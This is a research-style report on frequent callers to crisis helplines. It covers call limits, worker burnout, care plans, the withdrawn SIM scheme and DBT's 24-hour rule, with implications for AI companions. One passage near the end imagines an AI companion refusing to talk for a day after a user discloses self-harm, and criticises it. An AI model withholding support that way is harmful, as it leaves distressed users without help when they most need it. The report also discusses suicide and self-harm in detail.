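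Participants described the benefits of texting as "hit or miss". LaForge and colleagues write that no participant reported that texting worsened their distress, but they quote one who said that "as a teen it made me feel slightly worse". The participants were volunteers from one state, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are.

Wyn kept returning to text services despite not finding them very helpful. In a bad moment, Wyn took whatever help came to mind first, without thinking about how the last conversation had gone. A return visit is therefore poor evidence that the previous one helped. Samaritans Ireland (2025) found that callers more familiar with its service had a better experience. Repeated calls may improve the experience, but people whose first calls went badly are also less likely to keep calling.

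### Three explanations for the lack of change

Most frequent callers may show so little improvement because calling maintains the problem. Each call brings some relief, so the person rings again instead of finding another way to cope, as in the cycle Middleton described. Some of the literature Mishara and colleagues reviewed recommends limiting calls, partly to help callers regain control of their behaviour. If this explanation is right, people who call less should eventually do better, perhaps after a difficult period.

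There is a little evidence for this explanation. Pirkis and colleagues found a few intervention studies in which limiting calls or assigning the caller to one worker reduced calling and, to a lesser extent, suicidality, but these studies had significant limitations. In Study 1, callers' state barely changed during calls, which doesn't fit well with the idea that relief keeps the habit going. Occasional relief might be enough, though, and in a quarter of the frequent callers' responses in Study 2, the caller completely agreed that they felt better.

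A second explanation is that calling keeps chronically ill people from getting worse. Mishara and Côté describe the helpline as a key way of coping for these callers. If someone would otherwise have got worse, a month without change is a good result. If this is right, people who lose access to the line should deteriorate unless they find a replacement. On this view, researchers have been looking for the wrong outcome and should instead estimate how many hospital stays and suicide attempts calling prevents, which is hard to do without a comparison group.

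It is also possible that frequent callers could improve but are getting the wrong kind of service. Counsellors used a crisis model with people whose problems were chronic, and often showed little warmth. If so, callers would improve with a different kind of help, even if they called just as often. Mishara and colleagues add that repeated contact may have benefits that appear only after a long time.

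| Explanation | Usual service, usual number of calls | Usual service, fewer calls | Different service, usual number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling maintains the problem | Little change | Improvement in time | Little change |
| Calling keeps the person going | Little change | Deterioration | Little change |
| The service is the wrong kind | Little change | Little change | Improvement |

The three US studies cover only the situation in the first column of predictions, where all three explanations imply the same result. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the number of calls and the kind of service independently, and follow people for much longer than a month. Assigning a caller to one worker changes both, so if the caller improves, the first and third explanations would account for it equally well.

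Changes in how often people call don't show whether repeated calling helps them either. Even if the many people who fell below 30 calls the next month were doing better, they might have called less because they had improved. A comparison of callers' health before and after the service limited their calls would be more informative, but Mishara and Côté don't report one.

Different explanations may also hold for different people. Someone who rings out of habit, someone who needs steady support and someone reacting to a particular event could all make 30 calls in a month. I put most weight on the third explanation, because counsellors' behaviour varied so much and the training trial showed that their behaviour matters, but the evidence for it comes mainly from single calls.

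A company that runs an AI companion could test these explanations more easily than a helpline can, because it can change how the system responds and follow the same accounts for months. It would still have to find out how users were doing outside the conversation, because their mood at the end of a chat doesn't show whether the companion is keeping them well or keeping them stuck. Any test that reduced access would also need safeguards, since some users would get worse if the second explanation is right.

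## What does repeated calling do to the people who answer?

Answering a crisis line is tiring, but most workers aren't seriously distressed. Researchers have seldom measured what frequent callers add to the strain. Kitchingman, Caputi and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing*, surveyed 110 Lifeline Australia workers immediately before and after a shift, and again a week later. In an average shift, a worker took seven calls and talked to callers for just under two hours.

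Workers' overall mood was worse after the shift than before it, mainly because they were more tired and had less energy. Tension and confusion fell, while depression and anger stayed about the same. Everyone who completed the measures had low burnout and few symptoms of secondary traumatic stress, which is distress from hearing about other people's trauma. Ordinary stress was more common, and 36% of those who answered had at least moderate symptoms in the week before the shift, compared with 22% in the week after. Kitchingman and colleagues suggest that workers feel some distress in anticipation of a shift, but for anyone who works weekly, the week before a shift also follows the previous one.

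Workers recorded the length and subject of each call and whether suicide came up. They did not record whether the caller called frequently, so the study can't show how frequent callers affected them. Features of the shift, such as total talking time, did not significantly predict distress in the following week. In three of the four models the result narrowly missed significance, and a larger study might well find an effect.

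### What other surveys find

Willems, Drossaert and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Crisis Line Volunteering on Mental Wellbeing and the Associated Factors*, found only 13 studies of volunteers' wellbeing, none of which followed volunteers over the long term. The share of volunteers with problems varied with the problem measured, from 3% with suicidal thoughts to 77% with symptoms of compassion fatigue, which is stress from empathising with people in trauma.

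*Holding the Line* (Sercombe, Devine and colleagues, 2024), a larger survey of 422 Australian crisis workers in 2023, found more worrying results. About 30% had high or very high psychological distress, compared with 10% of the general population, and 20% had high compassion fatigue, though four in five got at least moderate satisfaction from helping. But the sample was not random, and 40% of the workers had experienced suicidal thoughts themselves at some point. People who have been through a crisis may be drawn to this work, so the job may not be the cause of their distress.

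Recent research on 988 covers staffing better than counsellors' distress. Matthews, Holliday and colleagues surveyed leaders of 159 of the 206 centres in mid-2025 for *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (2026). Of the leaders who gave staffing figures, 71% reported that their centre was understaffed, and 79% of all the leaders surveyed had difficulty keeping staff. The researchers did not ask counsellors how they were coping.

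Surveys of current workers also miss the people who have already quit. In *Burnout and Professional Quality of Life Amongst Crisis Hotline Responders*, a Canadian study from the COVID-19 pandemic, managers reported that they were short-staffed because responders had left or gone on leave under rising stress at work and at home. Their absence leaves more calls for the remaining responders.

### Are frequent callers the hardest part of the job?

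*How Demanding Is Volunteer Work at a Crisis Line?* (Willems, Drossaert and colleagues, 2021), a Dutch survey of 543 volunteers, is the best attempt to separate the strain of frequent callers from other sources of strain. Volunteers rated how often they met various difficult situations and how stressful each one was. The researchers multiplied the two scores to estimate each situation's impact, then correlated impact with the volunteers' general distress and their intention to leave within a year. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and 1 a perfect one.

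| Caller... | Volunteers who meet this regularly or more often | Stress (1–5) | Correlation with distress | Correlation with intention to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is suicidal | 18% | 2.8 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| insults, manipulates or picks a quarrel | 14% | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| is confused, agitated or gloomy from psychiatric problems | 86% | 1.9 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| complains and whines | 64% | 1.8 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
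| calls several times a day with the same story | 59% | 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

In a survey covering 16 caller situations, volunteers rated repeat callers as much less stressful than suicidal or abusive callers, and rated only one situation as less stressful than repeat callers. Yet the impact of repeat callers was about as strongly related to volunteers' distress as the impact of suicidal callers.

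Volunteers who were already distressed may have found everything harder, which would explain why such different situations have such similar correlations, and why the answers about all 16 formed a single scale in the statistical analysis. This seems more likely than small irritations wearing people down by happening on most shifts, but a survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right. The categories overlap, since a person who rings four times a day may also be ill, complaining and suicidal. Because the Netherlands has a separate suicide line, these volunteers took fewer calls from suicidal people than workers elsewhere.

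The way a service organises its work may matter more than who calls. Čopková (2026), in *Working Without Faces*, surveyed 73 paid helpline workers in Slovakia and the Czech Republic about three kinds of demand: the topics of calls, the behaviour of callers, and the way the service operates. The way the service operates was the strongest predictor of burnout, and call topics did not predict it significantly. This was a small pilot with a new questionnaire, but its findings fit the Dutch results, where volunteers with little contact with colleagues were more distressed and more inclined to leave.

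Workload and frequent calling are also hard to separate in principle, because frequent callers create much of the workload. In the Australian records, they made 60% of the calls. A researcher who adjusts for the number of calls therefore excludes from the estimate one of the main ways frequent callers could affect staff.

A better study would be fairly cheap because Lifeline's workers already fill in a sheet for each call. Calls go to whoever is free, so the mix of callers a worker gets on a shift is partly chance. If workers also marked frequent and abusive callers on the sheet, researchers could compare the same worker's mood after shifts with many such calls and after shifts with few.

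### One unit for frequent and abusive callers

*Veterans Crisis Line* (2025), by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, examines an attempt to take difficult calls away from ordinary staff. In 2017 the crisis line, which veterans reach by dialling 988 and pressing 1, set up a unit for "customers with complex needs". The unit takes calls from people who call very often, but also from people who are abusive, sexually inappropriate or threatening. Its staff get 32 hours of extra training, which includes techniques for helping callers rely less on the line.

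Responders report difficult callers to a review team, which can apply one or more of three measures:

- It can attach a written protocol to the caller's number, with guidance for whoever answers. The team is supposed to review this every 90 days.
- It can send the person's calls directly to the unit, also with a review every 90 days.
- It can make the caller wait, for 10 or 30 minutes according to officials, before the unit answers. A recorded message explains the wait, what behaviour would end it and what to do in a crisis. The team is supposed to review these waits weekly, and it can't impose them on anyone at high risk of suicide or at risk of harming themselves or others.

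GAO found that the team had reviewed 89% of the waits, 89% of the routing decisions and 81% of the protocols on time.

Until March 2024, a call to the unit moved to the main line if no specialist picked up within three minutes. Since then, it has moved immediately. By September, the average wait for these callers had fallen from 16 seconds to 8, and far fewer were hanging up before anyone answered. But main-line staff took more than 6,000 of the unit's calls in those seven months, compared with fewer than 14,000 in the previous three and a half years, so their monthly rate was at least two and a half times what it had been. As of March 2025, 84% of main-line responders had not had the unit's training.

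Officials assumed that main-line staff could manage by following the protocols. They also acknowledged to GAO that untrained responders may struggle with these calls and need longer to recover. Nobody had compared the quality of the two groups' calls. The Department of Veterans Affairs agreed to do so, with a target date of October 2025.

GAO also surveyed all 946 responders between May and July 2024. Main-line staff described problems with difficult or abusive callers from the unit's list. Of all respondents, 52% felt burned out, as did 48% of the 77 who worked in the unit. Among unit staff, 55% agreed that they had enough time to recover between callers, compared with 36% of main-line staff.

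These figures give no sign that regularly answering frequent and abusive callers causes more burnout than answering ordinary calls, but they are weak evidence. Only 51% of responders replied, and GAO did not check how they differed from those who didn't. The two groups also overlap because unit staff answer the main line too. Training, extra recovery time or the kind of person who joins the unit could be hiding a real effect.

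The survey can't show which of the unit's callers cause the strain, because the unit handles both people who call for support and people who call to harass. LifeLine International advises services to keep the two groups apart, and the Veterans Crisis Line partly does so in its rules for the main line. Responders must assess a frequent caller's risk of suicide or violence as they would anyone else's. They can end a sexual or abusive call after one attempt to redirect it, unless they have identified a risk of harm. But a frequent caller still enters the unit through a report of "disruptive behavior", which is a poor way to start helping someone who needs more support than the line can give. Separate teams, or at least separate records, would make more sense because the line could then find out which calls exhaust its staff.

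### How strain reaches the caller

A worker's strain can affect callers well before the worker burns out. For *Mental wellbeing in crisis line volunteers* (2021), Willems, Drossaert and colleagues held focus groups with 22 Dutch volunteers and interviewed eight who had left. Frequent callers irritated some of them, especially when a caller told the same story as last time and nothing had changed. Others found the repetition tiring. Some former volunteers had been bored by repeated conversations and couldn't concentrate on them. Some also felt their work was pointless when being able to call kept a person from looking for other help.

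Only the former volunteers mentioned boredom and pointlessness. These feelings may be part of why they left, or they may be easier to admit after leaving. Volunteers also described how a tired listener behaves. One drifted off during a long monologue until the caller asked whether anyone was still there. Others found it hard to end a call, listened for too long and then became curt.

Staff at 988 centres report similar frustration. Shields, Adams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 of them for *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*. One said the team groans when a familiar caller's name appears on the screen, because they know she will go over her trauma and reject every suggestion. The team handles her differently, this person explained, "because she's not suicidal". Shields and colleagues attribute much of this frustration to poor community services and training,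 but warn that it may also reflect bias against some callers.

That assumption about suicide is probably more dangerous than the groan, because a worker who has heard the same story fifty times may stop listening for changes in it.

Nobody has yet studied the whole sequence in which repeated calls tire workers, tired workers show less empathy, and callers do worse as a result. Mishara and Côté found low empathy in recorded calls, which fits this account, but they did not measure how the counsellors felt. Some evidence for the later steps comes from professionals. Kitchingman and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of psychologists admitted working when they were too distressed to be effective.

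### The people behind an AI companion

An AI companion does not tire of hearing the same story, but the people who support its users might. A company may employ staff to review chats its software flags or to take over when a user seems to be in danger, and helpline workers answer the users the companion refers to them. There is hardly any research on how AI crisis work affects reviewers and escalation staff, so helpline studies are the nearest substitute.

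Reviewing may be harder than answering calls in some ways. In the Australian study, suicide came up in just over half of calls but was the main subject of only 4%. Family and relationship problems were the most common subject. A reviewer who sees only chats flagged for suicide risk doesn't get that variety. Reviewers also miss the satisfaction of helping someone directly, and they may never learn what happened to the user. The Dutch volunteers who were more bothered by not knowing a conversation's effect were more distressed and more likely to plan to leave. But reviewers don't get shouted at, and they can pause between chats.

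Much of the queue may also be false alarms. If a company has 100,000 harmless conversations a day and its software wrongly flags 5% of them, checking each flag for two minutes would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. Users who mention suicidal thoughts every night would also appear in the queue every night. Reviewers could become as bored with them as people who answer calls do with frequent callers, and make the same unsafe assumptions.

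Staff who take over a live chat do much the same work as chat responders at the Veterans Crisis Line, who may have two conversations at once. In GAO's survey, 43% of chat responders said their workload can make it hard to attend fully to the people contacting them, compared with 31% of responders on the main phone line. Sercombe and colleagues also found somewhat more distress among chat workers than phone workers, after adjusting for age, experience and other differences. A company that gives its escalation staff several users at a time should expect similar problems.

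People contacted the 988 helpline about 6.5 million times in 2024, and most of its centres were short of staff a year later. Matthews and colleagues asked about staffing but not about who had referred the callers, so their survey can't show whether AI companions add to the demand or relieve it.

People who each call only a few times a month could together add a lot to a helpline's workload. Suppose that a companion gives the 988 number every night to 1,000 users in distress, and that each user calls on one night in ten. That makes 3,000 calls a month. The workers in Kitchingman's study took 6.8 calls in an average shift, and at that pace the calls would fill about 440 shifts. Each user would call only three times a month, so the helpline would not count any of them as frequent callers.

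## What happens when a helpline limits calls?

Limits seem to reduce the time helplines spend with frequent callers, but almost no evidence shows whether those callers end up better or worse off. A call limit restricts how often or how long a person may contact a service, or what they may contact it about. Samaritans, in the UK and Ireland, can stop answering calls from someone's number for 30 days. The American 988 line doesn't let its centres turn anyone away completely.

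### How Samaritans restricts a number

An automatic system at Samaritans' central office picks out heavily used phone numbers, according to the journalist Hunt, in *The Samaritans*. Once a number reaches 100 calls or 20 hours of talking in any 30 days, Samaritans takes these steps:

1. The caller hears a recorded message, instead of a volunteer, about wanting to discuss how they use the service.
2. The caller leaves a voicemail for the Caller Support Team with their name and number.
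3. A Caller Support Officer rings back to talk about how the person uses the helpline, why they may need it more than before, and where else they could get help.
4. The two of them see whether they can agree a support plan that lets the person keep talking to volunteers.
5. The restriction lasts 30 days if the person doesn't contact the team, if the team can't reach them, or if the team still thinks after the conversation that it should stay.

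Samaritans has a different rule for abusive callers. It blocks their numbers for 90 days, and for 12 months if volunteers report them again after that.

People in trouble don't spread their calls evenly over a month. Someone who talks for an hour and a half every day reaches the limit in two weeks, but a single crisis can last four to six weeks, according to crisis theory. The rule can therefore restrict people who are using the helpline for its intended purpose.

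Hunt describes a caller who may have been in this position, Helen Timson, a disabled campaigner with complex post-traumatic stress disorder. Her mother had died in suspicious circumstances, and Timson felt increasingly unsafe. When she rang, she heard the recorded message about how long she had spent talking to volunteers. The support team later offered her calls at agreed times, which she refused because she couldn't predict when she would need them. She felt she had been put "on the naughty step" and told Hunt she would never call again.

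The message gave the team's hours as nine to five, Monday to Friday. A caller who reaches the limit just after five on a Friday would wait almost 64 hours for the office to open, and no volunteer would do a risk check in that time. The restriction applies to the phone number, so the caller could ring from another phone, but anyone who shares the restricted phone would lose access too. Callers who want to discuss the restriction also have to give up the anonymity that may have drawn them to the helpline.

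### How 988 centres set limits

Vibrant Emotional Health runs 988 for the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a US government agency. Neither organisation allows centres to block or ban anyone from calling, chatting or texting. But 988 Lifeline guidance, updated in February 2024, lets a centre's supervisors limit the length, frequency, topics or purpose of a person's contacts. For example, a supervisor might allow someone one short contact per shift, or ask counsellors to work on only one immediate problem.

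Limits are supposed to benefit the caller as well as the centre. Supervisors should develop them with the caller where possible, and all staff should apply them consistently. A supervisor can explain a limit by ringing the caller or taking their next call, and should also ask what has and hasn't helped so far.

Counsellors must ask about suicide on every contact, even when they know the person well. Someone who has used up their allowance of calls should therefore still reach a person who checks their risk before ending the call. This matters more for safety than any difference in the numbers, because a recorded message can't assess whether the caller is at higher risk than usual.

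Some centres had strict limits before that update. *How suicide prevention hotlines struggle with repeat callers* (Cahan, 2023) describes the limits at Family Services of Northeast Wisconsin. The centre limited some frequent callers to 20 minutes a call and others to three calls over a set period. It referred a third group to services such as a warmline (a phone line for people who want to talk but are not in crisis) and then ended the call.

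A 20-minute cap is fairly mild, since the average call to Lifeline Australia lasts about that long. Sending people to a warmline is riskier because warmlines are usually less equipped for emergencies, according to the American Psychiatric Association.

Centres in 39 states had consulted Vibrant about restricting frequent callers, and staff across the country had flagged at least 1,000 people as "familiar". Vibrant had no common definition of that label, so some centres applied it after relatively few contacts, and a person's access could depend on which centre answered.

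### What the early studies measured

Three small studies from North America are the main evidence on reducing frequent calls, and only two of them involved limits.

*Therapeutic Management of Chronic Callers to a Suicide Prevention Center* (Barmann, 1980) studied 14 people aged 18 to 63 who had called five times a day for at least a month. The centre assigned each person in the treatment group a particular counsellor, capped each call at an hour, and rang them once a week instead of waiting for them to call. The treatment and control groups called about equally often at the start. After seven weeks the treatment group called significantly less than the control group, and the trend held at a nine-week follow-up.

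The cap is the least likely of the three changes to explain this result. A person who called five times a day and used the full hour each time would spend five hours a day on the phone, so the cap can't have affected most calls. It also didn't stop anyone from ringing back. The regular counsellor and the weekly call are more plausible causes, but Barmann introduced all three changes at once.

A Samaritans branch in southern Alberta, Canada, went further and adopted a policy of restricting repeat callers. Hall and Schlosar, in *Repeat Callers and the Samaritan Telephone Crisis Line* (1995), found that five months later, the time volunteers spent with these callers had dropped from 172.2 hours to 82.3. They report a fall of 48%, but that is the share that remained, and the actual fall was 52%. A drop was to be expected, since the policy restricted these callers. The study also had no comparison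 group and, according to Mishara and colleagues, no clear definition of a frequent caller.

Brunet, Lemay and Belliveau tried a gentler approach in 1994, in another Canadian study that Mishara and colleagues reviewed. Five frequent callers at low to moderate risk of suicide exchanged letters with five experienced volunteers for six months, and could still call the crisis line as often as they liked. Most made fewer and shorter calls. They found it soothing to reread the letters when distressed, although the suicidal urgency of their calls stayed moderate. The study had only five callers and no comparison group, and many frequent callers soon call less anyway, so the letters may not have caused the drop. Still, the study suggests that calls can fall without a limit.

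A drop in calls doesn't show that a caller's life has improved. A person may stop calling because they have recovered or found other help, but also because they have gone into hospital or given up on the helpline. All of these reduce the hours in a helpline's records, so Samaritans' restriction on Timson would count as a complete success if judged by hours alone.

Pirkis and colleagues mention a reduction in suicidality in their earlier review, but it comes from a single study, so this research can't show whether a limit would eventually help or harm callers.

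### Do limits give other callers a fairer chance?

Helplines usually justify limits by pointing to people who can't get through. Shelly Missall, who manages the Wisconsin service, told Cahan, "We're looking at our needs as a call center," and said it had to reach everyone else in the state who needed help. Samaritans also wants as many people as possible to get support.

The best argument for limits is that they free up time to answer other callers, at least where frequent callers take up much of a helpline's time. Lifeline Australia received 884,000 crisis calls in 2014 and answered 735,000, according to Pirkis and colleagues. If frequent callers made 60% of these calls, as they did in the records from 2011 to 2013, they made about 530,000. Reducing that number by 28% would, in theory, have let Lifeline answer everybody. The real gain would be smaller, because calls bunch together at busy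 times and some unanswered calls are the same person redialling.

The case for limiting calls is weaker in the United States, where people who called at least 30 times in a month made only 7% of calls. Cutting them off entirely would have freed at most about 7% of capacity, which wouldn't help much on a line with a serious staff shortage.

Limits also ration help by how much a person has already had rather than how much they need now. Chinmoy Gulrajani, a psychiatrist at the University of Minnesota, told Cahan that it is hard to decide who needs care first and whether calling often makes each call less serious. Frequent callers appear to be at least as suicidal as other callers, so putting them last isn't obviously fair.

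Fairness to other callers would justify limiting a frequent caller only when someone else is waiting. One proposal that Mishara and colleagues collected is to keep taking frequent callers' calls whenever staff are free. Samaritans counts a call on a quiet night toward its limits the same as one at the busiest hour. An AI companion rarely has a queue, so a company that wants to limit use would need a different reason.

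### Do limits prevent dependence?

Samaritans' Caller Support Team told Timson that calling very often may make people more dependent on the helpline, and that people contact it more as they come to rely on it. Missall similarly argued that callers in Wisconsin needed to build skills for managing by themselves.

But people also call more when their lives get worse, as Timson's had.

If open access created dependence, people with a 24-hour line would probably use it more and more. Buronfosse, Robin and colleagues (2024) provide a partial test in *The impact of a telephone hotline on suicide attempts and self-injurious behaviors*. They randomly assigned 315 patients in France with borderline personality disorder to a year of usual care, with or without a hotline. The disorder involves unstable emotions and relationships, and often repeated self-harm. Seven psychologists ran the hotline, and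 patients could call at any hour when they felt at risk.

Only 34% of the patients with access ever called, though many more had thought about it. The researchers suspect shame and fear of disturbing others kept some people from calling. Three-quarters of patients said just having the line available had helped them avoid harming themselves.

| Over 12 months | With hotline | Without hotline |
|---|---|---|
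| Patients followed to the end | 97 | 85 |
| Average suicide attempts per patient | 0.41 | 1.18 |
| Patients with at least one attempt | 29% | 31% |
| Average self-injuries per patient | 0.90 | 9.5 |
| Patients with at least one self-injury | 39% | 47% |

About the same share of each group attempted suicide, but the patients who did averaged 1.4 attempts with the hotline and 3.8 without it. The hotline seems to have helped people avoid repeat attempts more than it prevented a first attempt that year.

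These results are encouraging but uncertain. The researchers lost contact with 42% of patients and analysed only those who remained. The standard deviation in the group without the hotline was 30, so a few patients with very many self-injuries probably account for much of that gap. The researchers also did not recruit people who were already calling a helpline every day. Still, the trial does show that a hotline can stay open day and night to a high-risk group without most of them coming to depend on it.

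There is some disagreement even about which features of a helpline encourage dependence. The 988 Lifeline advises centres not to transfer people to a counsellor they ask for, partly because doing so may reinforce frequent contact. But callers in Barmann's study rang less after each was given a particular counsellor, and Mishara and Côté recommend letting callers keep their favourite helpers.

988 Lifeline also warns that people may make contact more often when a limit first begins. The increase could mean that the person is testing the limit before giving up an old habit, or that the limit has made them more desperate. Staff who expect the increase could easily attribute it to habit, so a centre that sets a limit should check how the person is doing as well as how often they call.

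### Do limits protect staff?

The surveys of helpline workers show little sign that frequent callers are more stressful than others, apart from the extra workload they create. Limits may still spare staff some tiring conversations, but nobody seems to have measured workers' strain before and after a helpline introduced limits.

Enforcing a limit can be a strain on staff. Ellen Dayan, who had relied on crisis lines after a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, later answered calls for a centre in Ohio. She told Cahan that managers increasingly pressed staff to limit how many times a week repeat callers could call or how long they could talk, and that the attitude was that these people were "clogging up the lines". She was appalled. She gave callers a list of about three dozen local organisations, many of which had months-long waiting lists, if they would take the person at all.

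Samaritans uses an automated message to tell callers about their limits, and a staff member discusses it with them later. This is easier on the volunteers, but it also means a restricted caller can't reach a volunteer. At a 988 centre, the counsellor has to hear how the caller is before enforcing the limit, which is safer for the caller although it is harder for the counsellor.

### What critics object to, and how the services reply

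Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Cahan that he knew of no evidence that restricting crisis services leads to good outcomes. He accepted that a service short of resources may have to ration care somehow. That seems right. A helpline may need limits to serve other callers, but it shouldn't present them as treatment without better evidence.

LifeLine International is more critical in its 2026 guide. It considers punitive denial of service and discretionary limits ineffective and inappropriate, and warns that they could be harmful. "Ineffective" is too strong if the aim is fewer calls. Mishara and colleagues, whose review the guide cites, also found too little data to support or reject any approach.

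The guide rejects only limits that punish people or that depend on a worker's discretion. It advises managers to set realistic goals for reducing frequent use, and notes that unmanaged frequent calling can harm the caller. It also recommends focusing each contact on a single problem, as a 988 supervisor might.

Hunt's main complaint is secrecy. She found Samaritans' policy on its website only under a heading about abusive and threatening behaviour, and asked how callers could know they were breaking a rule if they didn't know it existed. Samaritans does state both limits on a pilot version of its contact page, but a person in distress is unlikely to read the page before calling. Volunteers can't see callers' numbers, so the volunteer who takes a caller's ninety-ninth call has no obvious way of knowing that a warning is due.

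The services reply that limits are unavoidable and that they try to offer alternatives. Tia Dole, who led 988 at Vibrant, told Cahan that "boundaries need to be set for a certain group of people", and that Vibrant encourages centres to make sure these callers have a safety plan. SAMHSA said it was working with Vibrant to review the need for restrictions and was developing alternatives. Samaritans' support team argues that talking to someone early may reduce the risk of dependence.

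That last reply supports talking to callers early rather than blocking them. Samaritans' system already adds up talking time, so at 15 hours it could play a message inviting the caller to speak to the support team, while leaving the line open. Callers would know about the limit before they reached it, and some might never reach it.

### Serenity Integrated Mentoring

An English scheme for people who often contacted emergency services shows how badly limits can go wrong when a service judges them by how much they reduce demand. Serenity Integrated Mentoring (SIM), designed by former police officer Paul Jennings, placed police officers in mental health teams to help manage these patients. According to Liberty Investigates' *NHS trusts and police revive scheme*, his firm claimed that sending emergency services to repeated calls from people in crisis reinforced the behaviour. Limits on helpline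 calls are based on a similar theory.

NHS England, which leads the country's health service, endorsed SIM in 2016 (Centre for Mental Health, 2023). From April 2018 to March 2020, it paid a network of regional innovation bodies to help mental health trusts adopt the scheme (West of England AHSN, *Serenity Integrated Mentoring*).

The reported successes were largely savings and lower demand. Yorkshire & Humber AHSN's *Supporting people with complex mental health needs* estimated that SIM had saved services in Doncaster between £200,000 and £300,000 in its first year. The scheme mentored fifteen people there, so the estimated saving was roughly £13,000 to £20,000 per person. A service would save the same amount whether a patient no longer needed an ambulance or had become too frightened to ask for one.

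In 2021, patients and their supporters campaigned against the scheme as the StopSIM Coalition. Rethink Mental Illness (2021), a charity that met the campaigners, said their accounts strengthened its view that SIM lacked evidence. NHS England asked trusts to review their use of SIM and similar models, and in March 2023 told trusts to stop using them.

In its letter, NHS England (2023) ruled out police involvement in planned therapy, punitive approaches such as sanctions or withholding care, and discrimination against patients who self-harm, are suicidal or use services heavily. Practices that had come to light included contracts threatening patients with loss of services if they misbehaved, and care plans telling staff not to see a patient even in an emergency. Some patients had faced criminal sanctions for seeking help too often. NHS England also cited a 2022 national guideline on self-harm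 that forbids punishing people for using services heavily.

NHS England withdrew SIM because it was coercive and denied people care, not because a trial had shown that it failed. It also decided not to publish the full review it had produced with StopSIM. Medact's *Criminalising Distress* (2024), based on 18 months of interviews and freedom of information requests, reported that some police and health service schemes still used SIM's approach, including threats, exclusion and behaviour contracts.

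Restricting a phone number is much milder, since the helpline doesn't prosecute anyone or keep them from medical care. But NHS England also told trusts not to threaten to withdraw services to change a patient's behaviour, and some call limits come close to that. The letter doesn't cover helplines run by charities, though they would do well to hold their own limits to that standard.

### The 24-hour rule

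Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) has a more carefully reasoned limit. Marsha Linehan developed it for people with long-lasting suicidal feelings or self-harm. Patients have individual sessions and skills classes, and can ring their therapist between sessions for coaching. If a patient attempts suicide or self-harms, however, the therapist has no contact with them for 24 hours except at scheduled sessions. The rule does not apply to adolescents, according to *The 24-hour rule in DBT*, a training page from Psychotherapy Academy.

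There are two reasons for this. Extra attention straight after self-harm might make it more likely next time. Coaching is also meant to help the patient use a skill instead of self-harming, so after self-harm it is too late for that.

The therapist also invites patients to call before they self-harm. *Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder* explains that some patients find it hard to ask for help and may come to rely on self-harm to get it. If they can reach the therapist beforehand, they can get that help by asking for it. The rule changes when contact happens and doesn't aim to reduce it overall.

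No trial seems to have tested the 24-hour pause by itself. *Reviewing the availability, efficacy and clinical utility of Telepsychology* (van Leeuwen, Sinnaeve and colleagues, 2021) searched for research on phone contact in DBT and found no randomised trial of what this contact adds to the therapy.

The most relevant evidence comes from the first trial of DBT. Patients in DBT and in usual treatment made about the same number of calls a month. Patients who harmed themselves more often made more calls in usual treatment, but not in DBT. Linehan took this as evidence that DBT breaks the link between self-harm and extra contact.

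The trial is weak evidence for the DBT rule that therapists temporarily refuse calls after a patient self-harms. Refusing those calls will weaken the link between calls and self-harm whether or not patients benefit. The DBT patients also received the rest of the therapy, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the rule.

Evidence on calls tends to favour more contact. In one study that van Leeuwen and colleagues describe, patients who had more contact between sessions were more likely to stay in treatment and improved more. Those who overstepped their therapist's personal limits on calls did no worse. The study was observational, and patients who were doing well may have been more willing to call. Another study found an average of about two and a half calls a month, so therapists' fear of nightly calls seems exaggerated. The French trial also supports inviting people to call before they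 harm themselves, but it did not test refusing contact afterwards.

Even if the rule works in DBT, it depends on conditions that helplines lack. The patient has heard about it in advance, has a therapist who knows them, and will still see that therapist at the next session. A frequent caller may have none of these. The rule could also give people a reason to hide self-harm, just when someone needs to ask whether they are injured. An AI companion that refused to talk for a day after a user disclosed self-harm would be applying the penalty without the rest of the therapy.

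## Do care plans and planned contact work better than limits?

Planned contact seems to reduce calls about as much as limits do, without shutting anyone out, and most people who tried it liked it. But no trial appears to have compared the two. A large British study of a related approach for people who often call ambulances found no effect on emergency contacts or deaths.

### A named worker and agreed call times

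A care plan is a written plan, ideally made with the caller, for how a service will support them over repeated contacts. Pirkis and colleagues made one the centre of the service model they proposed in 2016. Lifeline's research foundation had commissioned their work because the line could answer a larger share of its calls if frequent callers rang less. The model therefore has to serve frequent callers better and also free up time for everyone else. It would work like this:

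1. The phone system flags a frequent caller's number, or a worker recognises the caller from what they say. The worker offers to put them through to a specialist, and the caller is free to decline.
2. The specialist explains the service. If the caller enrols, this conversation becomes their first session.
3. The two agree on the caller's goals, when and for how long they will talk, and what the caller should do in an emergency.
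4. At each session, the specialist asks how things have gone since the last one and follows up on any homework. They may use cognitive behavioural therapy to examine the thoughts that lead the person to call, or acceptance and commitment therapy to help them live with unpleasant thoughts without acting on them.
5. The calls may become less frequent. One option is to go from daily calls to two or three a week, then to weekly, fortnightly and monthly ones.
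6. Where it would help, the specialist and the caller's doctor work from a shared care plan. Many of these callers already see several doctors, so the aim is to get existing services to work together.

The specialists would have extra training in mental illness, loneliness and how people attach to others. They would work many shifts a week, including at night. Pirkis and colleagues suggest that helplines consider paying them. Mishara and colleagues note that paid staff may be more regularly available, but found no evidence that callers do better with them than with volunteers.

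This model includes limits too. The specialist sets boundaries and explains what will happen if the caller breaks them, and a caller who moves from daily to monthly sessions has accepted a tighter limit than most caps impose. But the caller has helped set the timetable and knows that a particular person will be there at the agreed time.

### What the caller gives up

Callers would have to give their names and contact details. The specialists would also give names, but could use pseudonyms. Pirkis and colleagues argue that using names builds trust and makes conversations more normal, and that callers and specialists need a reliable way to reach each other. For many callers, giving up anonymity is a loss, since it had helped encourage the people they interviewed to keep calling.

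Lifeline needs only a phone number and a preferred name to refer a caller to its counselling service, according to Lifeline Australia's *Steps for attending counselling*. A helpline could plan calls with those details alone, but it would need the person's real identity to share a plan with a doctor.

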